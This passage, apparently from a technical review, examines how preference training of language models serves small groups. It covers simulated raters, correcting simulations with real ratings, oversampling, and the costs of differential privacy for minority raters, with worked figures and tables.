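*Who Benefits from Alignment?*, by Berber and Oğuztüzün, takes simulation much further with its "10th Village". Llama-3 played 5,000 villagers whose ages, incomes and education levels followed US census figures. Each villager also had a job and personality scores. For each of ten everyday problems, such as losing a job or having no friends, the model indicated how much the problem bothered the villager, then wrote one response the villager would choose and one the villager would reject.

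This produced 50,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train a copy of Llama-3 with DPO. Llama-3 also judged, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the original and trained models' answers matched what each villager had wanted. Training improved scores by 0.075 points less for social problems than for financial ones. More educated villagers gained slightly more. The researchers treat both results as signs that standard training can favour some people over others.

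Each extra level of education added only about 0.0008 points, so the gap between the least and most educated villagers was less than 0.01. This effect was statistically significant only because there were so many simulated judgements. Its significance means that Llama-3 portrays educated people consistently, which could be accurate or could be a stereotype. It doesn't suggest that the difference exists in the wider population, as it would in a study of people. The write-up also reports that social problems bothered the villagers more than financial ones, but its regression results have the opposite sign.

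Berber and Oğuztüzün recognise that using Llama-3 at every stage is circular. They repeated the judging with the villagers' profiles removed or shuffled, and the education pattern remained. This shows that the pattern wasn't simply the judge's response to the profiles, but the same model had still generated the preferences. The researchers say future work should check those preferences against human data.

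The village also illustrates a problem with simulating rare groups. Because it follows the census, it has about 55 Indigenous villagers and ten Pacific Islanders. A developer could easily create a thousand more of each, but this would give the model no new information about either group. If a developer simulates a group because the model has little data on it, the simulation will lack the same information. Training on the results then reinforces the model's existing guesses.

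Simulated ratings can sometimes give a reward model useful information about a group. For example, a large model may have been trained on memoirs and forum posts by people with a rare disease, while the reward model has no comparisons from them in its training data. But without ratings from real members of the group, the developer can't tell useful information from a confidently repeated stereotype.

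### Correcting simulated ratings with real ones

Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of simulated ratings with a small number of real ones. Suppose simulated members of a group approve 70% of 10,000 answers. The developer picks 200 of those answers at random and has a different real member rate each one. The simulated members approve 69% of the 200, but the real members approve only 58%. The simulation is therefore 11 points too generous, and subtracting this from the full result gives

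70% − (69% − 58%) = 59%

The method estimates the simulation's bias instead of assuming it is zero. It still works if the simulation is poor, but the simulation then contributes little.

The precision of the estimate depends on two sources of error:

(standard error)² ≈ s²/10,000 + d²/200

Here s² is the variance of the simulated verdicts, and d² is the variance of the difference between the simulated and real verdicts on the same answer. More simulated ratings reduce only the s² term, which is already negligible. Suppose that, among the 200 answers, the simulation approves 34 that the members rejected and rejects 12 that they approved. Then d² is 0.218, and the standard error is 3.3 percentage points however many simulated ratings are added, compared with 3.5 from the 200 real ratings alone.

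The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, by number of real ratings. In the last column, the simulation is just as biased but differs from the members on only 13% of answers.

| Ratings by real members | Real ratings alone | With a simulation that differs on 23% | With a simulation that differs on 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 7.7 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,250 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

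A developer can get a slightly more precise estimate from a weak simulation by giving it less weight. The 59% estimate is the members' 58% plus the one-point difference between the simulation's results on all the answers and on the 200. Multiplying that difference by about 0.56 gives the smallest error in the 23% case and reduces the standard error with 200 ratings to 3.0 points. The simulation then reduces the error about as much as adding 75 members would. This helps when a group is hard to reach, but the developer still has to recruit the 200 members.

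The correction can't make up for ratings from only a few people or a single clinic. It corrects only the group's average approval, so it doesn't show which of the other 9,800 answers the group's members would reject. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest extending it to preference training but have not tested that.

It also corrects towards whatever the real raters say, even if they approve of a dangerous diet plan. To estimate how many answers are clinically dangerous, the developer should have clinicians rate the 200 answers. To learn how many feel dismissive, it should ask members of the group.

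### Oversampling where the simulation is worst

Mehrotra and colleagues used this kind of correction to decide whom to recruit. Their method first uses a random sample of human ratings to learn which kinds of people the language model predicts badly. It then collects more ratings from such people and weights the results so that the extra ratings do not distort the estimate. They compared this method with the same correction applied to a purely random sample, using 200 of a possible 1,000 human ratings for each.

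The next table gives the average error, in percentage points, for people aged 50 and over. The model was GPT-5.2. The numbers in brackets are the average number of ratings from this age group that each method used.

| Method | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no persona | 11.5 | 27.9 |
| Model alone, with persona | 12.9 | 28.4 |
| Correction with a random sample | 13.6 (9) | 5.6 (22) |
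| Correction with oversampling | 11.2 (12) | 5.2 (26) |

For offensiveness, a couple of dozen real ratings removed about four-fifths of the model's error. For politeness, there were only nine real ratings, and the corrected estimate was less accurate than the model's own. The formula predicts this when there are few real ratings, because a correction based on nine people adds nearly as much error from noise as it removes from bias.

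Oversampling helped the oldest group slightly, but on offensiveness it raised the error for people aged 18 to 34 from 2.4 points to 7.3 and the average error across age groups from 3.9 to 6.0. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore recommend the method to people who care most about the worst-predicted groups. In simulations, oversampling was most useful when a group made up less than 10% of the data and the model's error rates for different groups were more than 20 points apart.

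The method does not reliably favour minorities. On the offensiveness task, it collected an average of 6.8 ratings from Black participants, fewer than the 9.0 collected by random sampling. Like worst-group training, it can also favour a large group merely because its members disagree with each other. A developer who wants enough ratings from a particular small group should set a minimum for that group before letting an algorithm divide the rest.

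## What differential privacy protects and what it costs small groups

Developers need ratings from real members of a group to correct a simulation, so they still have to protect the people who supply them. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise, so that changing any one person's data would have little effect on how likely any particular final model is. The noise may obscure a small group's preferences, even when a large group's remain detectable.

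### What epsilon limits

Suppose a developer could train a model on either of two datasets, D and D′, which differ in a single record. Private training involves chance, so each dataset could produce many different models. A training method M is differentially private if, for any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the odds of any result. If ε is 0, no record has any effect and the model learns nothing. If ε is 1, a record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, and if ε is 8, nearly 3,000 times as likely. The other number, δ, allows for a small chance that the limit fails, often one in 100,000.

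In the earlier example, an outsider knew that 500 of a community's 5,000 members had taken part, and so estimated a 10% chance that a particular woman was among them. If the guarantee covers everything she contributed, studying the trained model can multiply the odds that she took part by at most e^ε. The outsider's estimate could rise to 23% if ε is 1, 69% if it is 3, and 99.7% if it is 8. These are worst cases, and real attackers usually learn less.

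The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever anyone later does with the model, as long as they don't use the original data again. Each new use of the data weakens the guarantee by adding to the total ε. If a developer trains five models on the same records with an ε of 1 each time, the combined ε can reach 5.

### One answer or a whole person

The privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) protect only the label, meaning which answer the rater preferred. They treat the prompts as public because developers usually take them from existing collections.

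That assumption fails when raters write their own prompts. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who has early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about changing medicines. Hiding which answer this person preferred would do little to protect them if the question could identify them. Cho and Sun therefore protect the prompt, both answers and the choice together.

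Even that guarantee covers only one comparison, and most raters make many. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67, so an ε of 1 for each comparison could add up to 67 for the person, which is effectively no protection. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the combined effect of all of a person's labels. This is much closer to what a volunteer would understand by privacy, but much harder to achieve when only three people represent a group.

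Developers also have to decide who adds the noise. In the central model, raters send their true answers and the developer adds noise during training. In the local model, each rater's device adds noise before sending the answers. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) studies the local model because the central one gives the developer access to the raw labels. Local noise protects raters even from a dishonest developer or a future owner of the data, but it reduces accuracy far more than central noise does.

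### Flipping answers at random

The standard local method is randomised response, which dates from 1965. When a rater chooses between two answers, their device sends the true choice with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite choice otherwise. If ε is 1, it flips 27% of choices. Anyone who later finds a record that the rater preferred a strict diet plan can't be sure the rater chose it.

The developer knows how often the devices flip choices, so it can correct the totals. If f is the chance of a flip and p is the true share of the group that prefers answer A, the share the developer receives is

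q = f + (1 − 2f)p

and solving for p gives an unbiased estimate. For example, if 90% of the group prefers A, about 68% of the records will say so. A developer who trained on those records without correcting them would think the preference much weaker than it is. Chowdhury and colleagues designed a training loss that makes this correction for reward models.

The correction also magnifies chance variation, because the developer divides by 1 − 2f, which is 0.46 when ε is 1. For an evenly split group, the standard error is 2.16 times as large, so 200 comparisons give about as much precision as 43 without privacy noise.

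| ε for each comparison | Chance of a flip | Growth in standard error | Worth of 200 comparisons | Worth of 1,250 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 4.08 times | 12 | 75 |
| 1 | 27% | 2.16 times | 43 | 267 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 times | 116 | 725 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.10 times | 164 | 1,024 |

The loss is greater when a group is nearly unanimous. If 90% of members prefer the same answer and ε is 1, 200 comparisons give only as much information as 18 would without the flips, because the original answers vary little and the flips add most of the variation.

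Local privacy therefore increases the need to oversample. With an ε of 1, a developer needs about 940 comparisons from an evenly split group to get the precision that a proportional sample's 200 would give without noise.

Protecting the whole person this way leaves almost no usable information if each rater makes many comparisons. To keep a person's total ε at 1 across 67 comparisons, the simplest version of the method gives each comparison an ε of 1/67 and flips 49.6% of them. If 19 raters each make 67 comparisons, all 1,273 together are worth less than a tenth of one ordinary comparison. If the same 19 people made one comparison each, their answers would be worth about four ordinary comparisons. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that the error under this method grows as each person contributes more.

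### Noise added by the developer

Chowdhury and colleagues worked out how much error each model of privacy adds when a developer estimates a simple reward model with d parameters from n comparisons. Apart from constant factors, the extra error is

local: (1/(e^ε − 1)) × √(d/n)

central: (a power of d)/(εn)

The error from local noise shrinks with the square root of n, as ordinary sampling error does, so adding local noise has the same effect as discarding a fixed fraction of the data, however large n is. The error from central noise shrinks faster and eventually becomes negligible compared with sampling error. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that no method can improve on these rates as n and ε change, though their simulations used only synthetic data.

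A simpler calculation shows how quickly central noise shrinks as the number of comparisons, n, grows. Suppose the developer wants to publish the share of comparisons that favoured answer A. If ε is 1 and the guarantee covers one comparison, the usual noise has a standard deviation of √2/n. If the guarantee covers a rater who made 67 comparisons, the noise must be 67 times as large, because that person can move the result 67 times as far. The table gives both standard deviations in percentage points.

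| Comparisons | Ordinary sampling error | Noise to protect one comparison | Noise to protect a whole rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 47 |
| 1,250 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.009 |

When a group has only three raters, protecting each person with differential privacy leaves the developer with almost pure noise, and with 19 the estimate is still poor. The best remedy is to recruit more people and ask less of each, though this spreads the burden over more of the group.

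Zhang and colleagues developed a way to protect all of a user's data with less noise. During training, every comparison produces a gradient, which is the change in the model's parameters that would make the rater's choice more likely. Their method averages each user's gradients, which reduces the differences between users. It then checks that most users' averages are close together, discards outliers, and adds just enough noise to hide the remaining differences.

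They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users who each supplied 50 comparisons. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those from the same model before preference training. When ε was 3, the privately trained version of Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, won only 39% of the time, so training had made it worse. When ε was 8, it won 63% of the time, but the privacy guarantee at that level is very weak.

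Discarding outliers is a serious problem for small groups. At each training step, the method always drops a user if fewer than half of the sampled users have similar gradients. If members of a 2% group want something most people don't, and their gradients differ enough to reflect it, the method will drop them. Raising their share to 12.5% wouldn't help. A developer could run the method on the group alone, so that members' gradients are compared only with one another, but 19 people are too few to hide one person well. Zhang and colleagues measured overall performance, so their tests don't show how often the method drops members of small groups.

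### Adding noise only to the reward model

Cho and Sun reduce the damage by choosing where to add the noise. Their method uses the preference data only to train a private reward model. An existing language model then writes several answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the best. Choosing among answers causes no further privacy loss, so the developer can use the whole privacy budget, ε, to train the reward model.

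Private training usually clips each gradient to a maximum length and adds noise in proportion to that maximum. In DPO, gradients can be extremely large when the model gives an answer a tiny probability, so clipping distorts them. Cho and Sun keep the language model fixed and train only a final layer that turns its internal numbers into a score. The gradients then have a known limit, and the developer rarely has to clip them.

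They trained on 32,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, using Gemma-2B-IT, and tested on 8,000 others.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model only | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private reward model and private tuning | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

Each figure is the share of test pairs in which the method scored the preferred answer higher; guessing would get 50%. The advantage is clear, although the comparison isn't perfectly even, because the first row uses the reward model's scores and the others use the language model's probabilities. Quadrupling ε barely improves the reward model, which suggests that the fixed language model limits its accuracy more than the noise does.

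*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) later reported results comparable to ordinary DPO on several benchmarks, which suggests that private DPO need not perform as badly as it did in Cho and Sun's test. Its method protects individual records, and the paper leaves protecting whole users to future work. Neither paper's headline results show how accuracy changed for small groups.

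Cho and Sun name learning from groups with different preferences as a next step. Training a separate reward model for each group needn't increase anyone's ε, as long as each person's data goes into only one model. But *PAFO*'s approach, which trains on everyone and then again on the minority, would use the minority's records twice. With an ε of 1 at each stage, most raters would have a total ε of 1, while members of the minority would have a total of 2, which is a weaker guarantee for the people with the most to lose from exposure.

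### Why "free" privacy isn't free for a small group

Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, found that in sufficiently large datasets, the noise added for central differential privacy has no effect on how quickly a method learns to choose the best answer. The result is correct, but how large the dataset must be depends on the hardest choice the method has to make.

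The method estimates how often raters prefer one answer to another, and adds noise in inverse proportion to how often they compared that pair. If ε is close to 1 and δ is one in 100,000, a pair that raters compared 5,000 times gets about 0.1 percentage points of noise, while a pair they compared 20 times gets about 24. Answers to a question that only people with a rare disease ask will have few comparisons and therefore a lot of noise, even if the dataset contains millions of other comparisons. The method can use information from related pairs, but only to the extent that the group's preferences follow the same pattern as other people's.

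Cho and Sun similarly find that the extra error from privacy fades once n exceeds about 1/ε², ignoring constants. That threshold, which seems low, describes the average result across all prompts. But for a group whose preferences can't be predicted from other people's data, the relevant n is the number of comparisons from that group.

The proof of the limit on how well any private method can do compares two hypothetical worlds that are identical except in one rare situation, where the best answer differs. Only a few records show which world is real, and differential privacy prevents the method from reacting strongly to any of them. A rare group with an unusual need is in the same position, because only a few records reflect that need.

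### Copying records instead of recruiting people

A developer with too little data from a group might copy the records it has. Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues (2024) prove in *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* that this weakens the privacy guarantee, because changing one person's record now changes every copy. To turn 200 comparisons into 1,250, the developer has to make as many as six extra copies of each. This raises an ε of 1 to 7, so one person's record could make a result up to about 1,100 times as likely, instead of at most 2.7 times.

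Copying records, like other forms of weighting, adds no information, and under differential privacy it also exposes the few people whose data the developer already has. Recruiting more people doesn't have this effect on privacy, because each new record appears only once.

A popular alternative, SMOTE, creates artificial records by blending similar real ones. Rosenblatt and colleagues show that its effect on ε can grow exponentially with the number of measurements in each record. They had more success generating synthetic data privately and training an ordinary model on it, though they tested this on tables of numbers, not conversations. Weighting can also be private if the developer clips each gradient after weighting it, but clipping then removes some of the extra weight.

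### Unequal losses of accuracy

Private training can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones, even if every record counts once. In the classic demonstration, *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the examples of the digit 8 to 500, compared with about 6,000 of each other digit.

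| Training | Accuracy on 8s | Accuracy on a common digit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Private, ε = 6.23 | 77% | 98% |

Clipping alone reduced accuracy on 8s only to 93%, and so did noise alone, but together they reduced it much further. A model makes bigger mistakes on unfamiliar examples, so their gradients are longer and clipping shortens them more. By the end of private training, the average gradient length was about 11 for common digits and 110 for 8s, and the clipping limit was 1. Clipping left roughly 9% of the gradient from a common digit and 1% of the gradient from an 8. Each batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, and the noise easily hid what remained of their gradients. Training for longer didn't close the accuracy gap between 8s and common digits.

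The same researchers found larger losses for tweets in African-American English, which had 1,000 examples, than for tweets in standard English, which had 60,000. They had simplified the task by adding an emoji that revealed the correct answer for most tweets, so the result is weak evidence of how large the losses would be in real use. Scarcity wasn't the only cause. In a test on wildlife photographs, private training hardly affected results for reptiles, although reptiles were relatively scarce.

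According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, later work found unequal losses even when groups differed only slightly in size and the privacy guarantee was loose. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes a different clipping limit for each group. This can narrow the gap, but the developer needs to know each person's group.

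Tests on language models have given more mixed results. In *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that private fine-tuning could make models worse at telling positive from negative examples when the text concerned a protected group. The size of the effect depended on both the data and ε.

Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, tested VaultGemma-1B, which Google trained with differential privacy from the start, with an ε of 2. It was less likely than two similar models to assign a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than an alternative. But it wasn't consistently fairer when it wrote text, answered questions or made predictions about people. One of the comparison models came from a newer family and the other was twice VaultGemma's size, so privacy may not explain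 all the differences.

None of these tests involved training a model on preference data and then asking members of a small group whether its answers had got worse. The 2019 results show that private training can reduce a model's performance much more for small groups than for others, but nobody has measured the size of this effect in a modern chatbot.

### When learning means memorising

Better clipping might not solve the problem, because some rare cases may be impossible to learn without relying heavily on one person's data. Vitaly Feldman made this argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). A model memorises an example's label if it predicts the label after training on that example but probably wouldn't have without it.

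Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many subgroups, a few common and most rare. Many of the rare subgroups will appear in the training data only once. During training, there is no way to tell whether such an example is a mistake or the only example of a subgroup that will appear again. If there are enough rare subgroups, a good share of these examples will be useful for later predictions, and ignoring them all will cause avoidable errors. The most accurate method therefore memorises them, including some that are mistakes.

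Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change a model's behavior. Suppose a model trained without one person's data would give a safe answer to an unusual question 10% of the time. With an ε of 1 covering all of that person's data, adding the data can raise the figure to at most 27%. With an ε of 0.1, it can raise the figure to at most 11%.

The limit loosens when more people have the same need, because their effects can add up. For the safe answer to become 90% likely, at least three people must supply it if ε is 1, and at least 22 if ε is 0.1, though training may need many more. So oversampling can let the model learn from several people, without depending on any one of them, what it could otherwise only have memorised from one person. This seems the strongest reason to use oversampling and differential privacy together.

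It is less clear how often chatbots face this problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of the research, cautions that the theory may not apply to more typical datasets. A language model has also learned a good deal about many rare conditions from its original training, so it may depend little on any one rater's feedback. The theory matters most for needs that very few people have written about.

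### What remains exposed

In the central model, the developer still has everyone's true answers. Differential privacy limits what outsiders can learn from the trained model, but it doesn't stop an employee from reading the records or a bankrupt company from selling them. Local noise would protect the answers in both cases, but it wouldn't hide who took part, since the developer or a recruitment firm has to contact and pay participants.

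Differential privacy also leaves facts about the group as a whole exposed, because they don't depend on any one person's record. A model trained with it can still learn to predict who else has a condition, and oversampling makes that easier.

Methods that protect only labels leave prompts exposed, which matters most for red-teaming. When someone with an eating disorder shows how a chatbot can be led into giving dangerous advice, the conversation is much more sensitive than the label marking the chatbot's failure. Randomly flipping that label would make the record less useful and protect almost nothing. Training can protect the whole conversation, but if only one tester found the failure, the noise added to hide that tester will tend to obscure the failure too. A developer would do better to restrict access to such records and have someone write new examples of the same failure without the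 tester's personal details.
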